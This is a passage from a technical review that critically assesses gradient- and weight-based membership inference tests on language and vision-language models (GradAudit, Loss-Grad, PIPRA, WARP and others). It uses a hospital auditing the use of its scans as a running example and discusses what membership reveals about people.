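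The test would be hard to transfer to CLIP because CLIP's training doesn't end with every pair matched correctly. The tester also needs a pool that contains a good part of the training data. The paper describes the test as competitive when the pool covers 10% of that data, which for CLIP would mean 40 million pairs.

### Gradient tests on language models

Three recent membership tests for language models have some of the highest reported scores in the field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, introduced GDS, which summarises a text's gradients and passes the summary to a classifier. G-Drift takes one training step that raises the loss on an item, then measures how the model's internal state changes. OR-MIA, from Song, Zhang and colleagues' *Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs*, adds increasing amounts of random noise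 to an input and records the gradient norm each time.

| Test | Reported result | Matched split? |
|---|---|---|
| GDS | AUC 0.90 to 0.96 on WikiMIA | No, members are older |
| G-Drift | AUC 0.90 to 0.9998 | No, non-members are later facts or false answers |
| OR-MIA | 87% to 98% accuracy | The paper doesn't give the source of the non-members |

GDS attaches small LoRA matrices to the model, runs one text through the model and calculates the gradients on those matrices without updating anything. It summarises each matrix's gradients in eight numbers, which describe how large they are, how concentrated they are, and where in the matrix the largest ones lie. A small neural network learns from these numbers for 30% of the labelled texts and scores the other 70%.

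GDS reached its highest WikiMIA score, an AUC of 0.96, on LLaMA-7B, but simple rules that don't query a model score higher. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all mentions of years from the texts, the AUC fell to 0.84, and other differences between older and newer articles would have remained. A classifier trained on one benchmark and tested on another reached only 0.66 or 0.68. If it had learned a general sign of membership, it should have transferred much better.

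Removing the column position of the largest gradients lowered the share of members found at an FPR of 5% from 84% to 62%, a larger drop than removing any of the other seven numbers caused. But this number is suspicious, because the order of units in a network is arbitrary and a position near the middle of a matrix has no meaning in itself. The position may only identify which units a text activates, which depends on the text's subject.

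Zhang and colleagues also used MIMIR, a harder benchmark whose members and non-members are more alike. The AUC was 0.57 to 0.59 on general web pages and 0.63 to 0.65 on Wikipedia. It was 0.95 for LLaMA-7B on a collection of generated mathematics problems, but LLaMA's developers didn't list that collection among its training sources. On the same problems, perplexity had an AUC of 0.31, so it separated the two groups in the wrong direction. Both results suggest that the groups differ for reasons unrelated to LLaMA's training.

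G-Drift's experiments are about fine-tuning, not pretraining. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on question-and-answer pairs to make them memorise the answers. The non-members were questions about later events, or questions with a plausible but false answer. Ranjan and colleagues describe the non-members as coming from the same distribution as the members, but any model that knows the facts will respond differently to true and false answers even before fine-tuning.

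The gradient step contributed little in their ablation. With all seven measurements, the AUC for the Llama model on WikiMIA was 0.960. Without the four that depend on the step, it was 0.950. The remaining three don't require a gradient: the loss, the raw score for the correct answer, and the position of the model's internal state along one random direction. The test set had only about 200 items, so sampling error alone could explain the 0.01 difference.

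Song and colleagues justify OR-MIA with a theorem that weights are at a local minimum of the loss if and only if the gradient is zero. A local minimum does imply a zero gradient, but the converse is false, since $w^3$ has a gradient of zero at $w = 0$ and no minimum there. Even a corrected theorem would apply to the total training loss, not to the loss on each member.

The results are hard to interpret. On The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, accuracy was 95.7% for a model with 70 million weights and 94.6% for one with 6 billion. Memorisation usually increases with size, so a test that detected it should do better on the larger model. Accuracy did rise, from 67% to 78%, when the test used only the gradient norm of the original text. The paper gives the calibration set as 1,000 items per class in one place and 30 in another, and puts the number of test items between 10 and 100. Without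 knowing where the non-members came from, readers can't tell whether the noise revealed membership or a difference between two kinds of text.

### Curvature around the input

OR-MIA's use of noise reflects a common belief that training leaves each member in a smooth, stable region, so small changes to the input should affect members and non-members differently. Some earlier tests are based on the more specific idea that a training text is at a local minimum of the loss, so slightly altered versions of it have higher loss. If so, the loss should curve upwards around members in every direction.

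FiMMIA, which compares an item's loss with the losses on altered versions, mentions unpublished experiments that checked this. The experiments estimated the total curvature around each input using Hutchinson's method, which averages $r^\top H r$ over random vectors $r$ whose entries are 1 or −1. $H$ is now the Hessian with respect to the input. For example, if a matrix has 3 and −2 on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places, the vector (1, 1) gives 3 and (1, −1) gives −1. Their average is 1, the sum of the diagonal. As a membership score for the language model GPT-J-6B, this estimate had an AUC of about 0.5.

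They then calculated the curvature of LLaVA-1.5's loss in the ten directions where it was strongest. Members and non-members looked the same. Both had a mix of positive and negative values, so the members were not at local minima. This is not very surprising, because training changes the weights rather than the input, and a step that lowers the loss on one scan usually lowers it on slightly altered copies too.

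The finding weakens the standard explanation for tests that perturb the input, but it doesn't count against the inverse-Hessian test, which uses curvature with respect to the weights. FiMMIA's own input alterations, such as masking words, are too large for local curvature to describe, and the paper says it is unclear why they work better than small random ones.

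## What have gradient and weight tests found on vision-language models?

Loss-Grad, a gradient test that Gomez designed for CLIP, found a real but very weak trace of training in a large CLIP model using a matched split. Other studies report far stronger results, but many of these come from fine-tuned models or from comparisons between different collections. Most of the strong results come from GradAudit, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2026.

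### Loss-Grad

Loss-Grad adapts the weakly supervised test of Ko and colleagues. It replaces the similarity with two numbers for each pair, the contrastive loss $L$ and the gradient norm $G$.

1. The tester collects pairs first posted after the model's release and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their losses and gradient norms.
2. For each pair in a large pool of unknown membership, the tester calculates how far the loss and the gradient norm lie below those means, and averages the two results:

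$$z_L = \frac{\mu_L - L}{\sigma_L}, \qquad z_G = \frac{\mu_G - G}{\sigma_G}, \qquad s = \frac{z_L + z_G}{2}$$

3. Pairs whose $s$ exceeds a threshold become presumed members.
4. The tester trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights its inputs and adds them up, to separate the presumed members from the known non-members. Its only inputs are $L$ and $G$. It then scores the pair in question.

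Suppose the known non-members have an average loss of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and an average gradient norm of 5.75 with a standard deviation of 1.50. If the hospital's pair has a loss of 0.26 and a gradient norm of 4.25, then $z_L$ is 1.2, $z_G$ is 1.0 and $s$ is 1.1.

The final classifier probably adds little, because its only inputs are the loss and gradient norm that determined its labels, and it can do little more than change their relative weight. It can't learn what a typical LAION caption looks like, which Ko and colleagues' classifier apparently did, but the loss and gradient norm themselves depend on where a pair comes from. With LAION members and non-members from other collections, Loss-Grad identified 84% of members at an FPR of 1%. On the matched split of CLIP-MIA-Bench, with the same architecture and about as much training data, it identified 1.75% at the same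 FPR, and its AUC was 0.534.

That is still better than cosine similarity, which reached 0.511, but the improvement may have little to do with gradients. Gomez doesn't report results for the loss alone or the gradient norm alone. The loss compares the right caption with the other captions in the batch, which corrects for images that resemble every caption, and this correction alone could account for the improvement. For example, if one image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the others, while a second has 0.27 and 0.10, cosine similarity ranks the first image higher but the loss ranks the second higher.

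### Does Loss-Grad need the weights?

As the derivation of its gradient showed, a tester needs only the image and text vectors and the temperature to compute Loss-Grad, and could try several temperatures if the right one is unknown. The test therefore doesn't require access to the weights, although Gomez writes that it does and calls it a white-box test. The result shows that CLIP's outputs contain slightly more evidence of membership than cosine similarity captures. It doesn't show whether gradients with respect to the weights would reveal more.

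His claim that the bound on the similarity gap doesn't apply to gradient tests was already doubtful in theory. His experiments don't test it either, because he reports Loss-Grad on the matched split only for the model trained on 400 million pairs. For that model, Loss-Grad's gap between members and non-members is about three times that of cosine similarity (0.121 standard deviations against 0.039). If Loss-Grad's gap is inversely proportional to the number of training pairs, its AUC at 2.3 billion pairs would be about 0.506, or higher if the gap shrinks more slowly. Running Loss-Grad on his two smaller models, which are public, would give a first indication of how fast the gap shrinks.

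### How GradAudit compares gradients

GradAudit does use gradients with respect to the weights, so it needs white-box access. It also needs reference data, with both members and non-members.

The gradient for a weight matrix has the same shape as the matrix, with one row for each of the layer's outputs and one column for each of its inputs. GradAudit treats every row and column as a separate vector, called a slice, because Zhu and colleagues expect different parts of a layer to do different jobs and retain different amounts of the training data. They use only the last three layers, which worked better than the last six or nine.

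Write $g_k(x)$ for slice $k$ of the gradient on item $x$. The test first averages this slice over $N$ known members, then measures how closely each item's slice points in the direction of the average:

$$\bar g_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_k(x_i), \qquad s_k(x) = \frac{g_k(x)\cdot \bar g_k}{\lVert g_k(x)\rVert\,\lVert \bar g_k\rVert}$$

Next, it checks which slices are useful. For each slice, it subtracts the average cosine similarity of the known non-members from that of the known members:

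$$\Delta_k = \text{mean}_{\text{members}}(s_k) - \text{mean}_{\text{non-members}}(s_k)$$

It drops ("masks") every slice whose $\Delta_k$ is 0.10 or less. An item's score is its average cosine similarity over the remaining slices.

This example has two slices, two known members, two known non-members and the hospital's pair. The members' average is (2, 2) in the first slice and (0.5, 0.5) in the second.

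| Item | Slice 1 | Cosine | Slice 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | (3, 1) | 0.89 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Member B | (1, 3) | 0.89 | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Non-member C | (2, −1) | 0.32 | (2, 0) | 0.71 |
| Non-member D | (−1, 2) | 0.32 | (0, 3) | 0.71 |
| Hospital's pair | (2, 1) | 0.95 | (−1, 1) | 0.00 |

The test keeps slice 1 because its $\Delta$ is 0.58. It drops slice 2 because members and non-members have the same similarity there, so $\Delta$ is zero. The hospital's pair therefore scores 0.95, which suggests membership. Without the mask, it would score 0.47.

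The test is also biased because it compares each member with an average that includes that member. In the example, comparing Member A with Member B alone would lower the cosine in slice 1 from 0.89 to 0.60. Even if the gradients were equally long and completely unrelated, each of the $N$ members would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with their average, while a non-member's would be about zero. With 100 members, a slice that doesn't help identify members would therefore have a $\Delta$ of about 0.10, right at the threshold. Comparing each known member with the average of the others would remove this bias.

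### Direction and length

In an experiment on BLIP, a model that judges whether a text fits an image, Zhu and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with other ways of comparing gradients. The AUC was 0.918 for cosine similarity, 0.810 for Euclidean distance, 0.802 for the sum of absolute differences, and 0.674 for the dot product. They conclude that the direction of the gradients indicates membership and that differences in their length obscure it.

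The dot product multiplies the cosine by the lengths of both gradients, so a member with a high cosine may still score low if its gradient is short. Suppose a member's gradient has a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 2, while a non-member's has a cosine of 0.5 and a length of 5. If the average gradient has length 1, the dot products are 1.6 and 2.5, so the non-member ranks higher. If members do have shorter gradients, this will happen often.

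It is less clear why members' gradients should point the same way. Zhu and colleagues write that training makes them "stable and well-aligned", and that non-members' gradients point in arbitrary directions. But at a minimum of the training loss, the members' gradients sum to zero, so they have no average direction to align with.

Training of real models stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The auditor may also use a different loss from the developers', or include weights that the developers had frozen. Members' gradients can therefore still have an average direction, but non-members' gradients might share it, so the argument for GradAudit depends on its experiments.

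### The seven comparisons

Zhu and colleagues tested six models, one of them on two datasets, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members each time. They describe the first five rows as pretraining. For the last two, they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a generative model, on 1,000 examples for five epochs.

| Model | Members against non-members | Loss (AUC) | Gradient norm (AUC) | GradAudit (AUC) | GradAudit, TPR at 5% FPR |
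|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | PMC-OA against ROCO | 0.532 | 0.505 | 0.665 | 24% |
| PubMedCLIP | ROCO, two portions | 0.595 | 0.527 | 0.810 | 26% |
| BLIP | COCO, two portions | 0.513 | 0.593 | 0.872 | 49% |
| LLaVA-Med | PMC-OA against ROCO | 0.573 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 14% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | COCO, two portions | 0.506 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 22% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | MedTrinity, random split | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.801 | 15% |
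| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | FashionGen, random split | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 67% |

GradAudit has the highest AUC in every comparison, including those with eight tests not shown in the table, but its lead varies greatly. On LLaVA-Med, a test that calibrates token probabilities against a reference text collection reached an AUC of 0.639, only slightly below GradAudit's. On FashionGen, a collection of product photographs with descriptions, the plain loss test found 65% of members at an FPR of 5%, and GradAudit found 67%. With 1,000 members, sampling error could explain this difference.

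The cleanest evidence that gradients can reveal membership when the loss doesn't comes from MedTrinity, a collection of medical images with descriptions. Zhu and colleagues drew members and non-members from it at random, and the gradient norm needs no labelled examples. The gradient norm scored 0.778, while the loss was close to chance at 0.528. GradAudit improved on the gradient norm by only 0.023, so the gradient's length seems to contain most of the signal on this dataset, unlike in the experiment on BLIP.

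However, the gradient tests were much better at ruling items out than at identifying members. GradAudit found 15% of the members at an FPR of 5%, whereas its AUC of 0.801 would imply about a third if the scores followed normal curves of equal spread.

When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of MedTrinity examples used for fine-tuning, GradAudit's AUC was 0.802 for 1,000 examples, 0.800 for 3,000 and 0.821 for 5,000. The first two figures are practically equal and the last rise is small, though they describe the results as consistent improvement. The signal did not fade as the dataset grew. If the gap between member and non-member scores had shrunk fivefold as the number of examples grew fivefold, the AUC at 5,000 would have been about 0.57. Five epochs took only about 310 steps with 1,000 examples and 1,560 with 5,000, so later steps had little chance to erase the effect of earlier ones.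 This fits the explanation that forgetting weakens the signal in pretraining more than dataset size itself does.

Detection was also easier on larger models. The AUC rose from 0.802 with two billion weights to 0.829 with three billion and 0.878 with seven billion. The Rényi entropy test also improved, from 0.550 to 0.724, so the larger models seem to have retained more of the training data in a way that affects their outputs.

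### An advantage that the loss test lacks

GradAudit is a trained classifier. It uses labelled examples to choose its slices and its direction, 200 of them by default and apparently from the same collections as the items it scores. A loss test uses no labelled examples, so a fair comparison would give the same labels to a classifier that uses the loss, the model's activations or just the images and text. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

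GradAudit depends heavily on labeled reference examples. With 100 instead of 200, its AUC on MedTrinity dropped to 0.731, below the 0.778 that the gradient norm reached without any.

It is also unclear whether the reference examples were among those scored in the test. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on 1,000 examples per dataset and describe all 1,000 as positive samples, so the known members used as references must have come from that group. Any that were scored again would have had an unfair advantage, because they had helped to form the average. If 200 of the 1,000 scored members had this advantage and outranked every non-member, an otherwise useless test would have an AUC of 0.60. This overlap could have inflated GradAudit's result, but it could not explain the gradient norm's, because the gradient norm uses no reference data.

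GradAudit's results on BLIP give some reason for concern. Its AUC is 0.872 in the main results but 0.914, 0.918 and 0.943 in three smaller experiments with 200 members and 200 non-members, although all of them appear to use the same default settings. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the largest difference. Scoring the reference examples themselves could explain it, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

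The hospital's main difficulty would be finding suitable reference data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that auditors use public collections that developers are known to train on, such as LAION. But if the known members are holiday photographs and the suspected item is a chest scan, their gradients will differ whether or not the model was trained on the scan. The hospital would need confirmed members that resemble its own pairs.

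### Members that were probably non-members, and the reverse

For two of the medical models, the member and non-member sets come from different collections. Zhu and colleagues chose ROCO, a collection of radiology images with captions, as a close match for PMC-OA, but PMC-OA also includes pathology images, which ROCO lacks. They ran no model-free baseline on either comparison. On LLaVA-Med, the gradient norm had an AUC of 0.432, more than five standard errors below chance, so it separated the collections in the wrong direction. GradAudit's AUC hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues reworded the prompt in five ways, which they read as a sign of memorisation. The AUC would be just as stable if GradAudit were detecting a difference between the collections.

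BiomedCLIP has a worse problem, because most of the "non-members" were probably members. The AUC of 0.665 would then mainly measure the difference between two sets of members. ROCO's images come from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and so does BiomedCLIP's training data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *BiomedCLIP* that they trained the model on PMC-15M, which contains 15 million pairs of figures and captions from all 4.4 million articles publicly available in the archive in June 2022. They held back only about 5% of the pairs for testing. PMC-OA, named earlier as the training data, is a different and smaller collection.

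The PubMedCLIP comparison, which uses two portions of ROCO, concerns fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (2021) introduced PubMedCLIP and describes it as an already pretrained CLIP fine-tuned on ROCO's roughly 80,000 pairs.

The membership labels may be wrong here too. For ROCO, Zhu and colleagues cite the second version of the dataset, *ROCOv2* (Rückert, Bloch and colleagues, 2024), which was released more than two years after PubMedCLIP. ROCOv2's training portion has 59,958 images, and at most 33,645 of them (56%) come from the original ROCO. The images in its validation and test portions come from 2021 and 2022. If the members came from this training portion, at least 44% of them could not have been in PubMedCLIP's training data.

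A perfect membership test would then have an AUC of at most 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78, because it would rank the wrongly labelled items no higher than the non-members. GradAudit's 0.81 is above that limit, so part of that score would have to come from the difference between older and newer images. This objection does not apply if the experiment used the original ROCO despite the citation.

### Was BLIP fine-tuned on COCO?

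Among the five supposed pretraining cases, GradAudit reaches its highest AUC on BLIP, where both portions come from COCO. But the model's last stage of training was probably on COCO alone. In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) first pretrained the model for 20 epochs on 14 million images, or a larger set, with COCO as one of several sources. They then fine-tuned it on COCO to match images with texts, using a contrastive loss and a loss for deciding whether a text fits an image.

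Zhu and colleagues describe their BLIP model as trained on COCO with those same two losses, which fits the fine-tuned version. Salesforce's public *blip-itm-base-coco* has a matching name. If they used it, the 0.872 applies to fine-tuning data and suggests little about detecting one pair among the hundreds of millions used in pretraining.

The best remaining evidence from an earlier stage of training comes from MiniGPT-v2, a generative model. GradAudit reached an AUC of 0.637 on COCO with this model, more than ten standard errors above chance, while the loss and the gradient norm were at chance. But COCO is a small curated collection that developers often use in several stages, so the result may not apply to web images. GradAudit and the hidden-state probes both had labels, and the probes reached a similar AUC on COCO with one model out of four. Comparing both methods on the same model would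 show whether gradients add anything beyond hidden states.

GradAudit's AUC on FashionGen is inconsistent. It is 0.927 in the main results but 0.850 for the unaltered originals in the experiment with altered images, although both use the same model family and dataset. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GradAudit beats the loss test, which has an AUC of 0.909, only on the higher figure. The two figures may come from different fine-tuning runs, in which case the choice of run affects the AUC more than the choice of test does.

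CLIP-MIA-Bench already makes a better test of GradAudit possible. It provides public weights and, in addition to the pairs used for scoring, about 200,000 members and 200,000 non-members that could serve as reference data from the right source.

### Shuffled captions

Zhu and colleagues compared three groups of image-caption pairs on BLIP to check whether GradAudit detects pairs or just familiar images and texts. The first group was training images with their own captions, and the second was held-out images with their own captions. The third was training images with the captions shuffled among them, so BLIP had trained on every image and every caption but not on those combinations.

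GradAudit separated true training pairs from shuffled ones with an AUC of 0.855. A test that detected only whether each image and each text had been in the training data would have scored about 0.5, so the result shows that GradAudit also responds to how they were paired.

The shuffled pairs differ from the true ones in two ways: BLIP didn't train on them, and their captions don't fit their images. A shuffled pair might put "a dog on a beach" next to a picture of a kitchen. Any competent model can detect that mismatch, even if it never trained on the caption or the image, and BLIP in particular was trained to judge whether a caption matches an image. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GradAudit detects a combination remembered from training.

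Zhu and colleagues also report an AUC of only 0.610 for separating held-out pairs from shuffled pairs. They say this is to be expected because both groups "lack proper pairing relationships". But the held-out images had their own captions, so they were properly paired even though they were not in the training data.

The low figure might mean that a matching caption has little effect on the score, or that two effects partly cancel out. Shuffled pairs might score higher because their images and texts were in training, but lower because they don't match. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but shuffling the captions of the held-out images would help, because neither the true nor the shuffled pairs would have been in training. If GradAudit still separated the two, it would be detecting whether the caption matches the image.

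A stricter experiment would use two equally accurate captions for each image, training the model on one and testing it with the other. A hospital would need this kind of evidence before claiming that a model had trained on a scan paired with its own report. If a healthy patient's report scores lower with a scan that shows a tumour, this may only mean the model can recognise a tumour.

### The Studio Ghibli estimates

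Zhu and colleagues also applied GradAudit to 810 frames from Studio Ghibli's animated films, each with a descriptive caption. They estimated what share of the frames each of three models had trained on, and compared the results with estimates from Min-K% and the Rényi entropy test.

| Model | GradAudit | Min-K% | Rényi entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 88% | 51% | 43% |
| LLaVA-Med | 91% | 31% | 24% |

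For MiniGPT-v2, the oldest of the three, GradAudit's estimate was 56%. The GradAudit paper concludes that newer models have had more exposure to copyrighted material and that the other tests greatly underestimate this exposure. But nobody outside the developers knows the true shares, so we can't tell which estimate is closest or whether any is close.

The procedure has the same weakness as the shuffled-caption experiment. For each frame, it subtracts the score with a random wrong caption from the score with the right one. Call the difference $\Delta$. To simulate a frame that the model never trained on, it takes the difference between two wrong captions. It then fits a mixture of two normal curves to the observed differences:

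$$p(\Delta) = (1-\pi)\,p_0(\Delta) + \pi\,p_1(\Delta)$$

The first curve, $p_0$, comes from the pairs of wrong captions and stays fixed. The procedure fits the second curve and the share $\pi$ to the data, and treats $\pi$ as the share of frames in the training data.

Suppose a model was never trained on any Ghibli film but interprets pictures accurately, so the right caption raises its score by three standard deviations on average. The score differences between two wrong captions centre on zero, while the observed differences between right and wrong captions centre on three. The best fit attributes nearly all the frames to the second curve, so the estimated share of frames used in training is close to 100% when the true share is zero.

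This could also explain the trend. Newer models are generally better at telling a right caption from a wrong one, so the estimates would rise even if exposure stayed the same. An estimate of 91% for LLaVA-Med would mean that about 740 of the 810 frames had been in the training data of a biomedical model. Zhu and colleagues point out that it builds on LLaVA, which learned from web data. That makes some exposure plausible, but exposure to so many of the frames would be remarkable. They also cite the collection as dating from 2025, after all three models came out. If the captions were also written then, none of the models could have trained on these pairs, although they could have trained on the frames.

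A simple check would have been to run the same procedure with MiniGPT-v2 on the held-out COCO images, where the estimate should be close to zero.

### Membership from learned prompt vectors

Prompt tuning trains so few weights that they can be examined directly. A developer freezes all of CLIP's weights and trains only a short list of vectors, which replace words such as "a photo of a" before each class name. A hospital could adapt CLIP this way to sort scans by diagnosis, then share the prompt vectors without sharing the scans.

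In *Your Prompts Are Not Safe*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors reveal their training images. Their test, PIPRA, never queries the tuned model.

1. The tester takes a dataset similar to the target's, divides it into subsets, and splits each at random into members and non-members.
2. For each subset, the tester trains a prompt on the members. These are shadow prompts, the equivalent of shadow models.
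3. A public CLIP-type model converts each prompt, joined to an image's class name, into one vector and the image into another.
4. The tester trains a small network to bring a prompt's vector close to those of its members and away from those of its non-members. A classifier then learns to predict membership from the result.
5. For the real target, the tester supplies the stolen or published prompt, the image and its true class.

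Across nine sets of labelled images, PIPRA had an average AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.797 for a test based on gradients. It found an average of 21% of members at an FPR of 1%, and 8% at an FPR of 0.1%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten classes, it found 5.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Each prompt was trained on four images per class, or 40 in total, so 5.3% is about two images.

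These conditions make membership easier to detect, because Bian and colleagues trained every prompt for 200 epochs on those few images and did no further training that could erase their effect. The paper doesn't explain how it chose the target's non-members and includes no model-free baseline. The results are a serious warning about sharing prompts tuned on a few patients' scans, but they don't show whether CLIP memorised its own 400 million training pairs.

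The test doesn't need the model's outputs, but this is only a small advantage when the tester has the prompt and knows which public model it belongs to, because the tester can then run the two together to get the outputs. The advantage is greater when the tester doesn't know the model, but the test is then less accurate. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects, accuracy was 87% to 100% with the right model and 67% to 83% with a different one.

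### Recovering a training mixture from the weights

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's weights to estimate what proportion of its fine-tuning data came from each of several known categories, such as news about sport or business. The paper tests this only on two small language models, BERT and GPT-2.

The method compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Since the weights are a running total of training steps, the difference between the two versions, $\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, points in the overall direction in which the data moved the model. WARP creates 15 intermediate models by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions. At each one, $\tilde\theta_t$, it measures how far a training step on a labelled example would have moved the model in that direction:

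$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-\nabla\ell(\tilde\theta_t; x_i)\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}, \qquad v_t = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \tilde\theta_t$$

Suppose fine-tuning moved the weights by (3, 4) and a training step on a sports article would move them by (1, 2). The value for that article is (3 × 1 + 4 × 2)/5 = 2.2. If a step on a business article would move the weights by (2, −1), its value is 0.4, so sport looks more common than business in the training data. WARP rescales these values and averages them within each category. It then converts the averages into proportions, using either a fixed formula or a small network trained on models whose data mixtures are known.

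The proportions estimated with the network were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal proportions gave an error of 15.4 points. A simpler method, which counted the examples whose loss had dropped most during fine-tuning, had errors of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2.

As with GradAudit, part of the network's advantage comes from labels, because it learned from 32 fine-tuned models with known mixtures while the loss method had no such training. Huang and colleagues write that their fixed formula, which also needs no such training, outperforms all the simpler methods. Their results show this only for GPT-2, where the formula's best error was 12.7 points. For BERT, its best error was 8.6 points, worse than the loss method's 6.3.

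WARP would need further testing before anyone could use it on a model such as LLaVA-Med, which is trained in several stages with different losses. It also needs the weights from before fine-tuning and labelled examples from every category. Even if it worked, the hospital would learn what share of the data was chest scans, but not whose scans they were.

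## What does membership reveal about people, and what reduces the leak?

Membership is most sensitive when everyone in the training data shares something private, such as a diagnosis. If a developer used every scan from a general hospital, membership reveals only that the patient had a scan there.

For a public photograph in a web crawl, membership usually reveals little more than that a crawler found the page. If the developers published their list of links, anyone can look the photograph up without a membership test. Among the exceptions, *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) cites a news report about an artist who found photographs from private medical records in a popular training dataset.

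The harm also depends on what the tester already knows. On a model fine-tuned on medical images, a flag from GradAudit at an FPR of 5% triples the odds of membership. That matters little if only one in 1,000 candidates was in the data. But an employer who knows that a colleague attended the hospital's cancer clinic might already put the chance of membership at one in four, and a flag would raise it to one in two.

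A model can also leak information that a test on a single image-caption pair doesn't measure. It may reveal that its developers used some of a person's data, what else was in a picture beyond what its caption mentions, or roughly what the picture looked like.

### Was any of a person's data in the training set?

Hintersdorf and colleagues designed a test for people rather than pairs. It needs only black-box access to a contrastive model.

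1. The tester collects up to 30 photographs of a person and puts the person's name on a list of 1,000 possible names.
2. For each photograph, the model picks the most similar name, written into a template such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
3. The name it picks most often is its answer for that template.
4. The tester repeats this with 21 templates and flags the person as a member if at least one answer is right.

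The photographs don't have to be the ones the developers used, because the test checks whether the model has learned to link a face to a name.

In the main experiment, the team trained CLIP models for 50 epochs on CC3M, whose makers had replaced names in the captions with words such as "actor". They added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities to the training data and left out another 100 as non-members. With 75 photographs of each member in the training data, the test identified more than 95% of members at a false-positive rate below 1.8%. On one architecture, it identified about two thirds of members who had 10 photographs each and 24.9% of those who had one.

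The two groups are similar but may not be matched. All 200 people came from one collection of actors, and each group had equal numbers of men and women, but the paper doesn't say whether people were assigned at random. The effect of adding photographs is more convincing because the same people became easier to detect when the models trained on more pictures of them, which a difference between the groups can't explain.

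The results for models trained on LAION's 400 million pairs are harder to interpret. The test found at least 69% of the members, all of whom appeared fewer than 300 times, and produced no false positives. But almost every celebrity the team looked up was in LAION, so they had 144 members and eight non-members. With only eight non-members, zero false positives is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 31%. The non-members were also all European actors, while most of the members came from a different list.

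Tests on single image-text pairs barely beat chance on a model of this size. Testing whether a person appears in the training data can work better, because every photograph of that person strengthens the same link between face and name. A hospital can prevent this version of the test by removing names from its reports. Hintersdorf and colleagues warn that other details, such as an occupation or a username, could be used instead of the name.

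### Testing a name without a photograph

An auditor who uploads someone's face to an untrusted model exposes that person again. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, therefore test names alone (PII stands for personally identifiable information). Their method starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until the image's vector is as close as possible to the name's vector. It repeats this $n = 100$ times and calculates two numbers from the resulting image vectors $v^{(i)}$, their average $\bar v$ and the name's vector $v_t$:

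$$S = v_t \cdot \bar v, \qquad D^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v^{(i)} - \bar v\rVert^2$$

$S$ measures how well the images match the name, and $D^2$ measures how much the images differ from one another. Two runs that ended at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give $D^2 = 0.5$, and two that ended at the same point would give zero. Cheng and colleagues expect a member's name to have a high $S$ and a low $D^2$. They calculate both numbers for 100 strings of gibberish and flag a name if at least three of four anomaly detectors classify it as unlike the gibberish.

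Another experiment used 100 celebrities as members and 100 as non-members. On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, accuracy was 91.7% when the training data had one photograph per member and 90.3% when it had 75. With a ViT-B/32 encoder, accuracy was only 68% and 69%, respectively.

Using 75 times as many photographs made no difference to the name test, which is suspicious because it made a large difference to the test by Hintersdorf and colleagues. The name test may detect only that the text encoder had trained on the name, or it may detect some difference between the two lists of names. Training a second model with the two groups swapped would distinguish these explanations. The reported running time of about 0.6 seconds is also hard to believe, because each run takes 1,000 steps and a name requires 100,000 gradient calculations.

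Some of the comparisons with older tests contain errors too. For the test by Hintersdorf and colleagues on ResNet-50, the published precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 61% on equal-sized groups, but the paper reports 68% to 69%.

### What does a model remember beyond the caption?

Suppose a report mentions a nodule but not the patient's pacemaker, which is visible on the scan. If a model links the report's text to scans with pacemakers, it may have memorized this patient's scan, or it may have learned that such reports often accompany scans with pacemakers. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, separate these explanations with the two-model experiment mentioned earlier. They trained models A and B on separate random sets of image-caption pairs, then compared the images each model retrieved for captions that only A had trained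 on.

Precision is the share of objects in the retrieved images that also appear in the original image, and recall is the share of objects in the original image that also appear in the retrieved images. Anything a model could infer from general patterns should help A and B equally.

To summarise a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues calculate a gap: the share of pairs on which A had the higher precision minus the share on which B did. Ties count towards neither share. For models trained on 10 million LAION pairs for 200 epochs, the gap was 9.1 percentage points. It shrank as the training set grew from one million to 50 million pairs, but did not disappear.

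This is the best-matched comparison among the experiments on people and images described here, because the pair stays the same and only the model changes. The gap measures how often A won, not by how much, so it doesn't mean that A memorised 9.1% of its pairs.

The gaps were much larger for the ten most exposed pairs, where A's precision and recall could exceed B's by more than 0.3. One of the paper's two rankings selects the pairs on which A identified the most objects, which would favour A even without memorisation. The other ranks pairs by how close the caption is to its nearest public image, which avoids most of this bias, and it also showed gaps above 0.3.

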